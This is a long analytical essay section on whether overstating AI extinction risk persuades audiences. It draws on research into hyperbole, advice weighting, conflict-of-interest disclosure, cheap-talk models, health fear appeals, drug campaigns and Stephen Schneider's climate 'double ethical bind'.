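Recent research suggests that sweeping and sensational language can reduce credibility, though the effect does not always last. *Generics in science communication* compared broad present-tense conclusions, such as "this treatment helps patients", with past-tense versions that describe only what happened in a study. Taken together, laypeople and experts rated the broad versions as applying more widely but as less credible. The broad versions are much milder than a claim about extinction, and participants rated the conclusions, not the people who wrote them.

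Discounting may also wear off. Petrova (2025), in *Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief*, reports on research in which readers at first doubted headlines that opened with words like "Shocking" but came to believe them over time. This could support using strong headlines, since readers eventually accept the claim. But a campaigner who announces a 20% risk and wants her audience to settle on 10% needs the doubt to last. If it fades and readers still remember the figure, they will end up believing a number she never believed herself.

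Different audiences may judge the same exaggeration differently. Researchers who study courtroom language showed people statements by crime victims, some containing hyperbole and some worded more plainly. Hyperbole lowered every measure of credibility among 32 people with forensic training or experience, but made the statements more believable to 32 jury-eligible members of the public. The groups were small, and a victim's account of an ordeal differs from a scientist's estimate of a risk. But if audiences for AI warnings divide in the same way, a strong title could persuade general readers while lowering its author's standing with the specialists whom journalists and officials consult.

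## How far beliefs move towards an extreme claim

A listener who takes a claim literally still has to decide how far to change her mind. If she thinks the risk of catastrophe is 2% and a researcher tells her it is 20%, she might stay at 2%, move to 20% or settle somewhere in between. Overstating a risk can work only if a stronger claim moves people further than a mild one. Psychologists have measured such shifts since the 1950s, mostly on questions with much lower stakes than human extinction.

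### Claims that grow more extreme

In 1966 the psychologists Bochner and Insko gave people messages that each recommended a number of hours of sleep a night, from eight down to zero. The messages came from either a very credible source or a moderately credible one. A separate sample thought seven or eight hours was about right, so the recommendations ranged from roughly what people already believed to something absurd.

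With the very credible source, opinions shifted more as the recommended hours of sleep fell, but the shift dropped sharply when the message advised no sleep at all. Nemecek (1985), in *The Effect of Disconfirmation and Discrepancy on Attitude Change*, notes that this drop does not appear to have been statistically significant. Nemecek concludes from this and earlier experiments that moderately credible sources, by contrast, change opinions most when their claims are moderately far from what listeners already think. The usual summary, that persuasion rises and then falls as claims become more extreme, therefore fits moderately credible sources better than very credible ones.

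Aronson, Turner and Carlsmith had found much the same in 1963. They argued that someone who reads a claim far from her own view usually can't argue with its author, so she either changes her mind or decides that the author isn't worth listening to. An author she admires is harder to dismiss. If this holds for AI, a Nobel laureate such as Geoffrey Hinton can make a more alarming claim than an unknown campaigner before people stop listening, and the campaigner may do better with a milder one.

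Listeners also respond to how surprising a claim is from a particular speaker. In an experiment that Nemecek describes, a convicted mobster and a prosecutor each argued for giving law enforcement either more power or less. Both were more persuasive and seemed more credible when they argued against their own interests. The sleep experiment could not separate the effect of surprise from the effect of distance, because a recommendation of no sleep is both unexpected from any expert and far from most people's opinion. Nemecek tried to separate them with 183 students at a small college, expecting distance to have no effect of its own, but it did.

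An AI company employee who warns about the company's products may therefore persuade people whom a full-time campaigner wouldn't, because the warning is more surprising. The employee loses this advantage with anyone who agrees with Gary Marcus that frightening forecasts are marketing for the companies. A campaigner known for alarming claims doesn't have that advantage when she exaggerates another one, because people already expect such claims from her.

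A message could have less effect when it is far from what the listener believes, for two reasons. She might take it to mean something milder, as people do with hyperbole, or she might understand it but give it less weight. Huang (2020), in *The Role of Psychological Discrepancy in Belief Change*, compared these explanations in an experiment on recommended prison sentences with 448 online participants. It varied both the length of the recommended sentence and the upper end of the range that people had in mind. The results best fitted a model in which distance reduces only the weight of the message. By analogy, someone who reads that the risk of extinction is 90% accepts that the author means 90%, rather than 40%, but gives the claim little weight.

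### The weight people give advice

Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, measured this weight directly. Students in Israel guessed the dates of historical events, saw another student's guess, and then gave a final answer. The weight of the advice is how far the student moved, divided by how far apart the two guesses were:

weight = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

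Suppose a student thinks the Suez Canal opened in 1905, hears that an adviser said 1830, and settles on 1885. She has moved 20 of the 75 years towards the adviser's answer, which is a weight of 0.27. The weight would be 0 if she ignored the adviser and 1 if she adopted the adviser's answer.

In the first experiment, 30 students answered 15 questions and earned a small bonus for accuracy. They gave the advice an average weight of 0.27, although an average of 0.44 would have produced the most accurate answers. The weight was 0.3 or less 58% of the time and 0.7 or more 22% of the time. The better-informed half gave the advice an average weight of 0.20, compared with 0.33 for the rest.

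Yaniv's explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinions but not for anyone else's. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, had already offered this explanation after finding that people gave advice less weight than their own opinions. They also found that people form a view of an adviser quickly, and that advisers may lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. If the explanation is right, a speaker could get people to give an accurate figure more weight by explaining her reasons for it.

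Two further experiments varied how far the advice was from the student's first answer. In one, 48 students saw real guesses by other students. In the other, 76 students saw figures that a computer produced by adding or subtracting a set number of years.

| | Near advice | Middling advice | Distant advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Real guesses: average distance** | 24 years | 50 years | 94 years |
| Weight, better-informed students | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
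| Weight, less-informed students | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| **Computed figures: distance** | 15–20 years | 40–45 years | 70–75 years |
| Weight, better-informed students | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Weight, less-informed students | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

People can give a more distant claim less weight and still move further towards it. In the experiment with real guesses, multiplying the weights by the distances gives a rough estimate of how far people moved. The better-informed students moved about 8 years for near advice, 14 for middling advice and 16 for distant advice, so the extra 44 years of distance between middling and distant advice added only about two years of movement. The less-informed students moved about 11, 27 and 46 years, so an extreme adviser had much more influence over them.

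These results partly support overstatement, because even well-informed people moved a little further when the advice was more extreme. But overstatement would mostly move people who know little about the subject. Specialists and their advisers have often formed a view already and would hardly respond to the extra exaggeration. The students also had no reason to suspect an adviser's motives, and every question had a right answer.

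### How much a speaker would have to inflate

The same idea gives a formula for choosing a headline. If *w* is the weight a listener gives to the claim, then

belief = prior + *w* × (claim − prior)

Suppose the researcher's estimate is 20%, and a listener starts at 2% and gives the figure she announces a weight of 0.3, close to Yaniv's average. If she announces 20%, he ends up at 7.4%. To move him the full 18 points to 20%, she must announce a figure 18/0.3 = 60 points above his prior, which is 62%. Other listeners hear the same 62%, and any who also start at 2% but give it more weight end up above 20%.

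| Listener's weight | Belief after "20%" | Belief after "62%" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.8% | 8% |
| 0.3 | 7.4% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 16.4% | 50% |

With equal numbers of each kind of listener, the honest figure leaves people an average of 10.8 points from the researcher's estimate, and the inflated one leaves them 14 points away. The inflated figure gives the smaller average error only if fewer than about 24% of the audience give it a weight of 0.8, assuming the rest are split evenly between weights of 0.1 and 0.3. The researcher would need to know whether her audience was below that threshold. Yaniv's students gave a weight of 0.7 or more on 22% of occasions, which is too close to 24% to be much help in choosing between the figures.

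The calculation also assumes that the weight stays the same as the claim gets more extreme. If the listener who would have given a weight of 0.3 gives only 0.17 to a claim as far from his own view as 62%, he ends up at 12.2%. At that weight, even a claim that catastrophe was certain would move him only to 18.7%, so no claim she could make would bring him to her own estimate.

### Listeners who know about the bias

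*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that people who know a speaker has a reason to exaggerate generally correct for it too little, and that warning them can make the advice worse. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, describes the experiment in full.

The experiment involved 147 students and six jars of coins. Some students, the estimators, saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away and guessed its value. Others, the advisers, examined the jars closely, knew that each held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value for an estimator to read. Estimators always earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator was accurate, but others earned more when the estimator guessed high. In one group, estimators saw a bold note under the advice disclosing that the adviser's pay depended on how high the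 estimator guessed.

| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, no warning | Adviser paid for high guesses, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average advice | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Average estimate | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Estimators' average error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |

The warning made advisers exaggerate more. Cain suggests that some were compensating for the disbelief they expected, and that others felt free to mislead people who had been warned. The warned estimators took about $4 more off the advice than the group whose advisers wanted accuracy, but the advice they received was almost $8 higher.

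The warned estimators guessed $18.14 on average, almost exactly the jars' average value of $18.16, because the advisers' exaggeration cancelled out people's tendency to guess too low. Yet the warned estimators had the largest errors of the three groups. Their guesses varied much more, since some people believed inflated advice that others largely ignored.

Cain repeated the experiment with 261 people and the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, keeping each adviser with the same estimator throughout. Advisers suggested about $204,000 on average when they were paid for accuracy, $236,000 when they were paid for high estimates, and $255,000 when they also had to disclose this incentive. This time estimators discounted the advice significantly after the disclosure, but its effects on both sides' earnings were similar to those in the earlier experiment.

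People find it hard to ignore a number even when they know it is worthless. In another of Cain's experiments, 112 students answered questions about quantities such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low. Their answers followed the suggestions, and telling some of them that the suggestion came from someone who wanted an artificially high or low answer made no significant difference.

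Cain also cites a mock trial in which a plaintiff asked for either $15–50 million or $50–150 million. The median awards were $15 million and $50 million respectively, although the judge had said that the lawyers' recommendations were not evidence. This is some of the best evidence that an extreme figure can succeed. But the mock jurors had little idea of the right answer and had to produce a number, whereas a reader of an article about AI doesn't have to settle on any probability.

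Later work qualifies these results. *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021) reports laboratory experiments in which clients could choose advisers by reputation. The advice showed little self-serving bias until the experimenters introduced disclosure, which led to bias that clients found hard to detect. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) accept that laboratory experiments disagree, and argue that disclosure works best when an experiment makes it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), a follow-up study, found that people discounted biased advice better when they saw unbiased advice beside it. Public arguments about AI often put competing estimates side by side, which may help listeners notice an inflated one, though nobody tells them which estimate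 is unbiased.

### Judging the claim and the speaker together

Estimators in these experiments could learn why an adviser might exaggerate, but someone who hears an alarming claim about AI usually has to guess the speaker's motives, partly from the claim itself. A worked example shows how one message can change a listener's view of both the danger and the speaker. Its numbers are illustrative and don't come from any experiment.

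Suppose a listener thinks there is a 2% chance that a danger is real and a 60% chance that the source is reliable. A reliable source has a 90% chance of making a strong claim if the danger is real and a 2% chance if it isn't. An unreliable source has a 50% chance of making it either way. For a milder claim, a reliable source's chance of making it when there is no danger rises to 30%, and the other probabilities stay the same. The table shows what would happen in 10,000 such cases.

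| | Cases | Source makes the strong claim | Source makes the milder claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger real, source reliable | 120 | 108 | 108 |
| Danger real, source unreliable | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| No danger, source reliable | 5,880 | 118 | 1,764 |
| No danger, source unreliable | 3,920 | 1,960 | 1,960 |
| Total | 10,000 | 2,226 | 3,872 |

A source makes the strong claim in 2,226 of the cases. The danger is real in 148 of these, so hearing the claim raises her belief in the danger from 2% to about 6.7%. The source is reliable in only 226, so her trust in it falls from 60% to about 10%. The milder claim raises her belief to 3.8% and lowers her trust to 48%.

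The strong claim changes the listener's belief more than a weaker claim does, and it damages her trust much more. If she were certain the source was reliable, the claim would bring her belief to 48%, but she finds it easier to believe that the source is unreliable. Her trust falls just as far when the source is sincere.

The lost trust weakens the speaker's later warnings. Suppose he later makes an equally strong claim about a separate danger, which the listener also puts at 2%. Her belief in the new danger rises to 5% if he made the milder claim the first time, but to only 2.4% if he made the strong one. A speaker who will address an audience once might accept that loss, but most people who warn about AI expect to do so for years.

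Listeners who are already worried react differently. Someone who initially gives the danger a 40% chance moves to 70% after the strong claim, and her trust in the source falls only from 60% to 53%. The Harvard audience whose median estimate was 40–60% would be roughly in this position. A campaigner who tests a headline on people like them will see a large effect with little loss of trust, and may not realise how it sounds to a sceptic.

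The results in this example depend heavily on how often the listener thinks unreliable people make such claims. If the first listener thought they did so 5% of the time instead of half the time, the strong claim would raise her belief from 2% to 26% and lower her trust in the source by only a few points. A strong warning is convincing when people rarely hear one from someone who would give it whether or not it was true. Campaigners who exaggerate make such warnings more common, which makes everyone else's less convincing.

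### If everyone overstates

Economists have studied what happens when listeners expect exaggeration. Their starting point is a 1982 model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, in which a speaker knows a figure that the listener doesn't and wants the listener to think it is somewhat higher than it is. Both are fully rational and know about this bias, and the speaker faces no penalty for lying.

Suppose that a risk is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%, and that the speaker always wants the listener to believe a figure 10 points above the true risk. If he believed exact figures, she would add 10 points, and he would learn to subtract them, so she would add more. He therefore can't trust exact figures, but he can trust two vaguer words. If "low" means anything below 30% and "high" means anything above, he believes 15% on hearing "low" and 65% on hearing "high", the middle of each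 range. A speaker who knows that the risk is exactly 30% wants him to believe 40%, which is 25 points from either, so she doesn't mind which word she uses. She prefers to say "low" when the risk is below 30% and "high" when it is above, so he can believe both words.

The listener isn't fooled on average, so the speaker gains nothing from her bias. Both are worse off, because the listener can no longer tell a risk of 35% from one of 95%. A speaker who only wants people to reach her own estimate has no such bias, but listeners can't easily distinguish her from a biased speaker.

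People seem able to adjust when exaggeration becomes normal. In *Communication in context*, by Casella, Kartik and colleagues, participants made non-binding promises to share some of $10 with a partner, who then decided whether to play. When two people competed for the same partner in the laboratory, the average promise rose from a little under $5 to between $5.60 and $5.90. The amounts they shared did not rise significantly, and partners did not expect them to. A $6 promise under competition led to about the same payment as a $5 promise without it. But people who promised $7 tended to share little, so a promise well above the new norm was a sign that the person should not be trusted.

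Everyone in this simple game knew what the others stood to gain, but real audiences also include people who don't adjust for exaggeration. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) adds credulous listeners, who take every statement literally, in a model where the quantity being reported has no upper limit. The speaker wants the average belief to exceed the truth by *b*. Experienced listeners work out how much she is inflating and subtract it, so she can raise the average only through the credulous ones. If they make up a share *α* of the audience, she overstates by *b*/*α*.

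For example, a campaigner who thinks that AI will eliminate 10 million jobs might want the average listener to believe 12 million. If a quarter of the audience takes her figure at face value, she has to overstate by 2/0.25 = 8 million and announce 18 million. That quarter believes 18 million, everyone else works out that she means 10 million, and the average is 12 million. If only a tenth of the audience takes her figure at face value, she has to announce 30 million. As the public becomes more sceptical, she has to exaggerate more, and the people who still believe her end up further from her real estimate.

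Stockbroking may be the clearest real example of how people respond to exaggerated claims. Kartik and colleagues cite evidence that analysts' overoptimistic recommendations deceive some investors, and that investors respond differently to the same recommendation. According to figures Cain quotes, analysts' "Buy" recommendations outnumbered "Sell" ones by about 6 to 1 in the early 1990s and 50 to 1 by the end of the decade.

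Ottaviani and Squintani (2006), in *Naive audience and communication bias*, found that when some listeners are credulous, the speaker's message is more precise than it would be if every listener were strategic, although it is also inflated and leads to a biased action. An experienced listener who knows the usual inflation can recover the true figure, which isn't possible in Crawford and Sobel's model.

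Honest speakers are at a disadvantage when listeners expect exaggeration. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models speakers who are deterred from lying by conscience, penalties or the effort of faking evidence. Almost all of them still exaggerate, because listeners expect it and would take a truthful statement to mean less than it says. They exaggerate less when the deterrents are stronger, which suggests that public records of people's estimates, and criticism of those who inflate them, could help honest speakers.

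Claims in Kartik's model also have an upper limit, as probabilities do. Speakers whose beliefs are near that limit have little room to exaggerate, so they all make the same extreme claims and listeners can't tell them apart. If everyone in a debate about AI exaggerated the risk, a researcher who believed it was 70% might sound just like Yudkowsky.

Further down the scale, listeners can still tell speakers apart, but they underestimate what the honest ones believe. Suppose a second researcher, who never exaggerates, thinks that AI will eliminate 18 million jobs. If she says so to an audience used to campaigners who add 8 million, the experienced listeners conclude that she means 10 million. To make them believe 18 million, she would have to say 26 million, and the credulous quarter of the audience would believe that figure.

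## What health fear appeals show

People who warn about AI usually want listeners to act on the warning as well as believe it. Health campaigners want the same, and psychologists have spent about seventy years testing whether frightening people achieves this. They call the method a fear appeal, a message that describes a threat vividly to get people to take a recommended action, such as quitting smoking or getting vaccinated.

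### Danger control and fear control

The best-known theory of fear appeals is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. As Moussaoui, Claxton and Desrichard (2021) describe it in *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, people's responses depend on how they judge the threat and their efficacy. People see a threat as greater when they think it is more severe and more likely to affect them. Efficacy is their belief that the recommended action works (response efficacy) and that they can carry it out (self-efficacy).

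Suppose a woman reads in a leaflet that radon, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground, may be building up in her home and could give her lung cancer. If she thinks the danger is small, she throws the leaflet away. If she is worried and also reads that a fan under the floor removes most of the gas and a local builder can fit one in a day, she will probably phone the builder. Witte called this response danger control.

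If she is frightened but sees nothing useful to do, she may deal with the fear by not reading further, avoiding the subject or deciding that the scientists are exaggerating. This is called fear control, and *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* (2026) lists avoidance, minimisation and rejection of the message among its forms.

The theory therefore predicts that a stronger warning will produce more action from people who believe in the remedy and more denial from people who don't. This conflicts with the assumption, made by advocates of overstatement, that listeners discount warnings by a steady amount. Moussaoui and colleagues measured denial partly with the statement that the information "has been exaggerated". If people think this because they feel helpless, doubling a figure to offset their disbelief may increase that disbelief.

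### How much difference fear makes

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 248 samples totalling 27,372 people. Each experiment compared the attitudes, intentions or behaviour of people who received a frightening message with those of people who received a milder message, a neutral one or none. The average effect was *d* = 0.29, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.35.

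*d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals differ from one another. With a *d* of 0.29, the average person in the frightened group scores higher than about 61% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if the message had no effect. If 30% of people would have been vaccinated anyway, an effect of this size would raise the proportion to about 41%.

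The effect was larger when the message included a statement about efficacy (0.43) than when it did not (0.21). In the vaccination example, the proportion would rise to 46% with such a statement and 38% without it. Messages recommending a one-time action also worked better (0.43) than those recommending a repeated one (0.21).

Tannenbaum and colleagues identified no circumstances in which fear appeals backfire, meaning that no category of message, behaviour or audience they examined had an average effect significantly below zero. Individual studies did find harm. The effect was −1.23 in one sample of 46 women, though it was 3.01 in another sample of 72, and results varied far more than chance would explain. In about four-fifths of the samples, people answered on the day they saw the message, so the average mostly describes immediate reactions.

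### The dispute over efficacy

Two years earlier, in *Threatening communication*, Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013) had used much stricter criteria for including experiments and reached a less favourable conclusion. They accepted only experiments that varied threat and efficacy in every combination and measured behaviour. In the radon example, an experimenter would need four leaflets, a mild and a frightening one with information about the fan and the same two without it. Only six studies qualified. A more threatening message changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (*d* = 0.31), and efficacy made a difference only when the threat was high (*d* = 0.71).

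The two reviews roughly agree that fear works when people believe in the remedy, but they disagree about what happens when people don't. The table shows five of the studies listed by Tannenbaum and colleagues that tested a frightening message under both conditions.

| Subject of the warning | People in each comparison | Effect with low or no efficacy information | Effect with high efficacy information |
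|---|---|---|---|
| Bulimia | 22 | −0.60 | 1.40 |
| HIV | 30 | −0.19 | 0.76 |
| Breast cancer | 55 | −0.19 | 0.10 |
| Smoking | about 277 | −0.01 | 0.81 |
| Lack of exercise | 40 | 1.42 | 1.22 |

In the first four studies, fear appeals had no effect or did harm when efficacy was low and helped when it was high, as Witte's theory predicts. The exercise study doesn't fit this pattern. Most of the samples were small, so the exact figures are unreliable.

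Low-efficacy messages can also cast doubt on the remedy instead of just leaving it out. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) quotes several of these messages. In the low-efficacy groups, people in the bulimia study read that it would probably be difficult to admit the problem to a stranger, and people in the HIV study read that they could become infected even while using a condom. Campaigners rarely discourage people like this. They are more likely to say nothing about the remedy, which may do less harm.

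The dispute became heated when Kok, Peters and colleagues (2017) argued that frightening people changes their behaviour only under "specific, rare circumstances". Seven commentaries followed in 2018. Malouff (2018), in *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour?*, summarised the group's case that no convincing experiment had shown fear appeals working without high self-efficacy, and that smokers have little confidence that they can quit. The practical question was whether governments should keep putting frightening pictures on cigarette packets. Albarracín, who had worked on the 2015 review, replied with White that fear appeals do change behaviour in laboratory experiments.

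By the end of the exchange, both sides accepted that fear has at best a small effect on people who don't believe they can act, unless something else raises that belief. They still disagreed about whether a frightening message merely does little for such people or makes them behave worse. They agreed that perceived risk is only one of many influences on health behaviour, and Kok's group doubted that it would turn out to be the main reason people start or stop smoking.

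Bigsby and Albarracín then separated the two kinds of efficacy. They pooled 158 comparisons with almost 20,000 people, measured only intentions and behaviour, and found an average effect of 0.31. Messages stating that the recommended action works had an effect of 0.35, compared with 0.18 for messages without that statement. Telling people they were capable of the action made no difference (0.29 with the statement, 0.31 without). However, only one of the pooled papers varied self-efficacy independently, so the evidence that it is unimportant is weak.

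In a smaller analysis of 19 comparisons, Bigsby and Albarracín measured what efficacy information added to frightening messages. The effect was about 0.8, more than twice the average effect of fear. Some of the comparison messages cast doubt on the remedy, which probably inflates the figure. Even so, a campaigner would probably gain more by adding a description of a remedy that works than by making the threat sound worse.

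That advice sometimes fails too. Moussaoui and colleagues tested a Red Cross online course about illnesses such as cancer and diabetes with 230 people in Mexico and Chile. One group saw only videos about the dangers of their unhealthy habits. Two other groups also got practical advice on changing those habits, either before or after the videos. The groups did not differ significantly in their intention to change. The study had enough participants to detect a medium-sized effect but could easily have missed a small one.

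In the same experiment, people who felt more able to act expressed more denial, the opposite of what the theory predicts. The denial measure had only two questions and was not very reliable, but the result is a reason to be cautious about fear control. There is better evidence that remedies help than that fear without a remedy turns into denial.

Newer research has not settled the question. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024) reviews 54 articles, 42 of them published since 2020, without pooling their results. Fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. In the only study that measured whether people got vaccinated, adding a fear appeal to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference.

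### Stronger messages and overstated ones

These experiments mostly compare a stronger message with a weaker one, and neither meta-analysis classified messages by accuracy. The experimenters seldom asked whether people understood the risk accurately afterward or would trust the same source again. A message that stated twice the true risk would count as a success if it led more people to see a doctor.

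A message can also be stronger without overstating anything. Tannenbaum and colleagues describe a 1984 study by Siero and others that encouraged women to examine their breasts. Both texts gave the risk of breast cancer as one in fourteen, but the stronger one added "You also run that risk!" It also contrasted breast cancer with cancer of the uterus, from which most women recover, while the weaker text contrasted it with lung cancer, which kills most patients. The stronger text had an effect of 0.24 on the behavior of 269 women more than two weeks later. A researcher who believes that AI poses a 10% risk could similarly keep that number and add that "everyone" includes the reader and the reader's children.

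Advocates of overstatement need evidence that stronger messages achieve more. Tannenbaum and colleagues compared the highest level of fear with the middle one in 21 samples where experimenters had used at least three levels. The difference was −0.05, with a confidence interval from −0.34 to 0.24. They concluded that once a message depicts moderate fear, depicting more adds nothing but does no harm, though the interval is wide enough to include a useful gain or a real loss.

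Most people would probably find a 10% chance of everyone dying at least moderately frightening. If so, announcing 20% may produce little extra action. But the experimenters made messages more frightening in many ways, such as by using more graphic descriptions, so their results may not apply to a change in a stated probability. It is also unclear whether the most frightening messages frightened people more than the moderate ones did, because fewer than a third of the samples in the whole review measured fear. Bigsby and Albarracín mention more recent work that followed the same people over time and found that persuasion does not keep rising as a person becomes more afraid.

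Source credibility has received less attention. Tannenbaum and colleagues could not analyse it because most experimenters said too little about who the message came from. One study on their list varied it, and the effect was 0.25 for a highly credible source and 0.06 for a less credible one, with 134 women in each comparison. Chance could explain the difference. If the difference is real, a speaker who loses credibility by exaggerating also becomes less able to frighten people into acting.

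One of the oldest experiments comes closest to testing whether a frightening message survives criticism. In the early 1950s, the psychologists Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave high school freshmen in Connecticut messages about dental hygiene that contained different amounts of frightening material. According to *Psychic defenses against high fear appeals* (2024), the least frightening message persuaded the most students to adopt the recommended habits. The paper also recounts what happened when the researchers later exposed the students to contradictory claims. Those who had received the most frightening message were easily persuaded that it was false, while those who had received the mildest one resisted.

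Warnings about AI constantly meet rebuttals, so this result matters more for them than a same-day change in attitude. But it comes from a single experiment, and later research has not supported the idea that strong fear generally works worse than mild fear. Nothing in the account suggests that the frightening message was inaccurate, so the fear itself may have made the students easy to win over.

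### Drug education

Anti-drug campaigns are the usual example of exaggeration destroying trust, but much of the support for this comes from people's impressions. It is plausible that teenagers hear a drug will ruin their lives, see friends take it without disaster, and then stop believing official warnings about any drug.

*Practitioners' perspectives on unintended effects of illicit drug use prevention* is a 2024 study based on interviews with Australians who work in drug support. They mostly agreed that audiences dismiss government advertisements showing extreme cases. An advertisement may show a person on methamphetamine smashing hospital windows, for example, but viewers know that most users don't become violent and conclude that it isn't about them. The campaign *Stoner Sloth*, which showed cannabis users as human-sized sloths unable to do simple tasks, became a joke.

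Violent methamphetamine users exist but are unusual, so the advertisement is more like a worst-case scenario about AI than an invented statistic. The practitioners know their clients well, but they were describing how they thought audiences reacted. They also said that some young people distrust the government anyway, so it is hard to know how much distrust the advertisements caused.

Audiences can turn a message into a joke even when it doesn't exaggerate. *Just say know* (Mold, 2021) compares two British campaigns of the 1980s. England's "Heroin Screws You Up" used shock and fear, and many experts criticised it for stigmatising drug users. Scotland's "Choose Life Not Drugs" tried to be more positive, and experts received it better. Some members of the public appropriated and subverted both messages.

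The most suggestive experiment is one by Smart and Fejer from 1974, which Tannenbaum and colleagues include in their list. Frightening messages about marijuana had almost no effect on people's intentions (−0.05 in a sample of 856 people and −0.17 in one of 249), while messages about a fictional drug had a very large effect (1.66 in a sample of 194). People could compare the marijuana warnings with what they had seen or heard from friends. They had no such information about the fictional drug, so they had little reason to doubt the warnings.

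The experiment still doesn't isolate exaggeration. No warning about a fictional drug can be accurate, and opinions about marijuana may have been hard to change for other reasons. To test exaggeration, an experimenter would have to give some people an accurate warning and others an inflated one, let everyone learn the true risk, and then see how each group responded to a new warning from the same source.

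AI has something in common with both drugs. Many people use chatbots and may compare warnings with their own experience, but nobody has experience of superintelligence. Exaggerated claims about chatbots would probably meet the same indifference as the marijuana messages, while exaggerated claims about superintelligence could be as persuasive as the messages about the fictional drug until people have evidence to compare them with.

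### What a listener can do about AI

Health campaigners can usually offer a remedy that an individual controls. Someone who fears tetanus can get vaccinated and is then protected, whatever other people do. Someone who fears that AI will kill everyone can write to a politician, sign a petition, join a protest or vote for a candidate who promises regulation. These actions are easy, so self-efficacy may be high, but response efficacy is probably low because one letter seems unlikely to affect what companies do in the United States, let alone in China. Bigsby and Albarracín's results suggest that response efficacy matters more.

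Environmental messages may be the best available comparison for AI risk, since one person's effort hardly changes the outcome in either case. In Bigsby and Albarracín's review, fear appeals about the environment had an average effect of 0.06 on intentions and behaviour, compared with 0.55 for cancer. Tannenbaum and colleagues, who also counted attitudes, found 0.24 for environmental and social topics. Frightening messages about shared problems may therefore change opinions more than actions, although the two reviews used different sets of studies and neither tested this explanation.

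Overstatement could make the problem worse. Suppose that at the start of 2030 a forecaster thinks AI will probably be able to do any office job by 2038, and she wants a treaty that would take six years to negotiate. Readers who believe that estimate can see that there is time. If she puts 2032 in the headline instead, readers who believe it may decide that a treaty would come too late and that supporting one is pointless. Inflating a 10% risk to 90% may have the same effect if readers take the number to mean that nothing can be done.

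A strong claim can also include a remedy. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* implies that people will be safe from superintelligence as long as nobody builds it, and in one ending of *AI 2027* a company slows down and things turn out well. The difficulty is convincing people that others will cooperate. When J.D. Vance said he didn't know whether the government could pause AI, because China might not pause too, he was doubting the remedy more than the danger. Evidence that China would keep to an agreement might have eased his doubt, but a more frightening forecast would not have.

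Vance has far more power to act on a warning than most people who read about AI, because as a senator she can draft a bill or call a hearing. If Witte's theory is right, the same blunt message could prompt officials to act and leave ordinary voters trying not to think about it. A speaker who tests the message only on officials would miss the effect on voters.

Trippenbach and colleagues said that warnings of extinction had not mobilised the public partly because people are reluctant to think about death. The health research doesn't strongly support this explanation. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no general sign that mentioning death made fear appeals less effective, and the message mentioned death in 89 of the samples they pooled. However, those messages were about illnesses and accidents that might kill the individual, and they usually recommended a way to avoid them.

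For a campaigner, the most useful findings are that people respond better when they believe the action works and when they have to do it only once. She could give her real estimate of 10% and ask readers to phone their representative before a vote on a particular bill, citing a real vote that phone calls changed. If she exaggerated what a phone call can achieve, she would mislead readers about the remedy instead of the risk, and those who phoned and saw no result might not phone again.

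## Climate catastrophe messaging and its backlash

Scientists and campaigners have warned the public about catastrophic climate change since the 1980s, so the record of how people respond is much longer than it is for warnings about AI. Critics often say these warnings have caused a backlash, but they use the word for three different things. Listeners may stop believing the problem is real (disbelief), or they may believe it but do less because the situation seems hopeless (paralysis). Opponents may also quote an alarming claim to discredit whoever made it, whether or not anyone's beliefs change (ammunition).

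### Schneider's "double ethical bind"

In the summer of 1988, heat, drought and fires in the United States put the greenhouse effect on magazine covers. Stephen Schneider, a climate scientist at the National Center for Atmospheric Research, had argued for years that human emissions could change the climate. But in an editorial that year, *The Greenhouse Effect and the U.S. Summer of 1988*, he wrote that the link between the weather and global warming was gaining credibility mostly through repetition. He feared that if the next summer was cold and wet, scientists would lose public interest and "some of our credibility as well".

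He said that scientists faced a "double ethical bind". The scientific method required them to state their doubts, but most also wanted to prevent harm, which required public attention. A 20-second television spot could reach 50 million people but left no time for caveats. He dealt with this by comparing a region's summer climate to a roll of dice with perhaps 120 faces, some warm and some cold. Greenhouse gases replace some of the cold faces with warm ones, but nobody can tell from a single hot summer whether the odds have changed.

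Schneider described the bind again in *Discover* magazine in October 1989. He said scientists in effect promise to tell the whole truth, including every doubt, but as human beings they also want to reduce the risk of disastrous climate change. He said this required public support and a lot of media coverage, "so we have to offer up scary scenarios", make simplified and dramatic statements, and say little about any doubts. He thought no formula could resolve this and each scientist had to decide on the right balance "between being effective and being honest", adding, "I hope that means being both."

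Schneider was talking about leaving out caveats and choosing frightening scenarios. He did not suggest giving a figure higher than one's own estimate, so the remark isn't a defence of deliberate overstatement as defined here. But someone who leaves out every doubt can mislead people with true statements, so critics had some reason to find the passage troubling.

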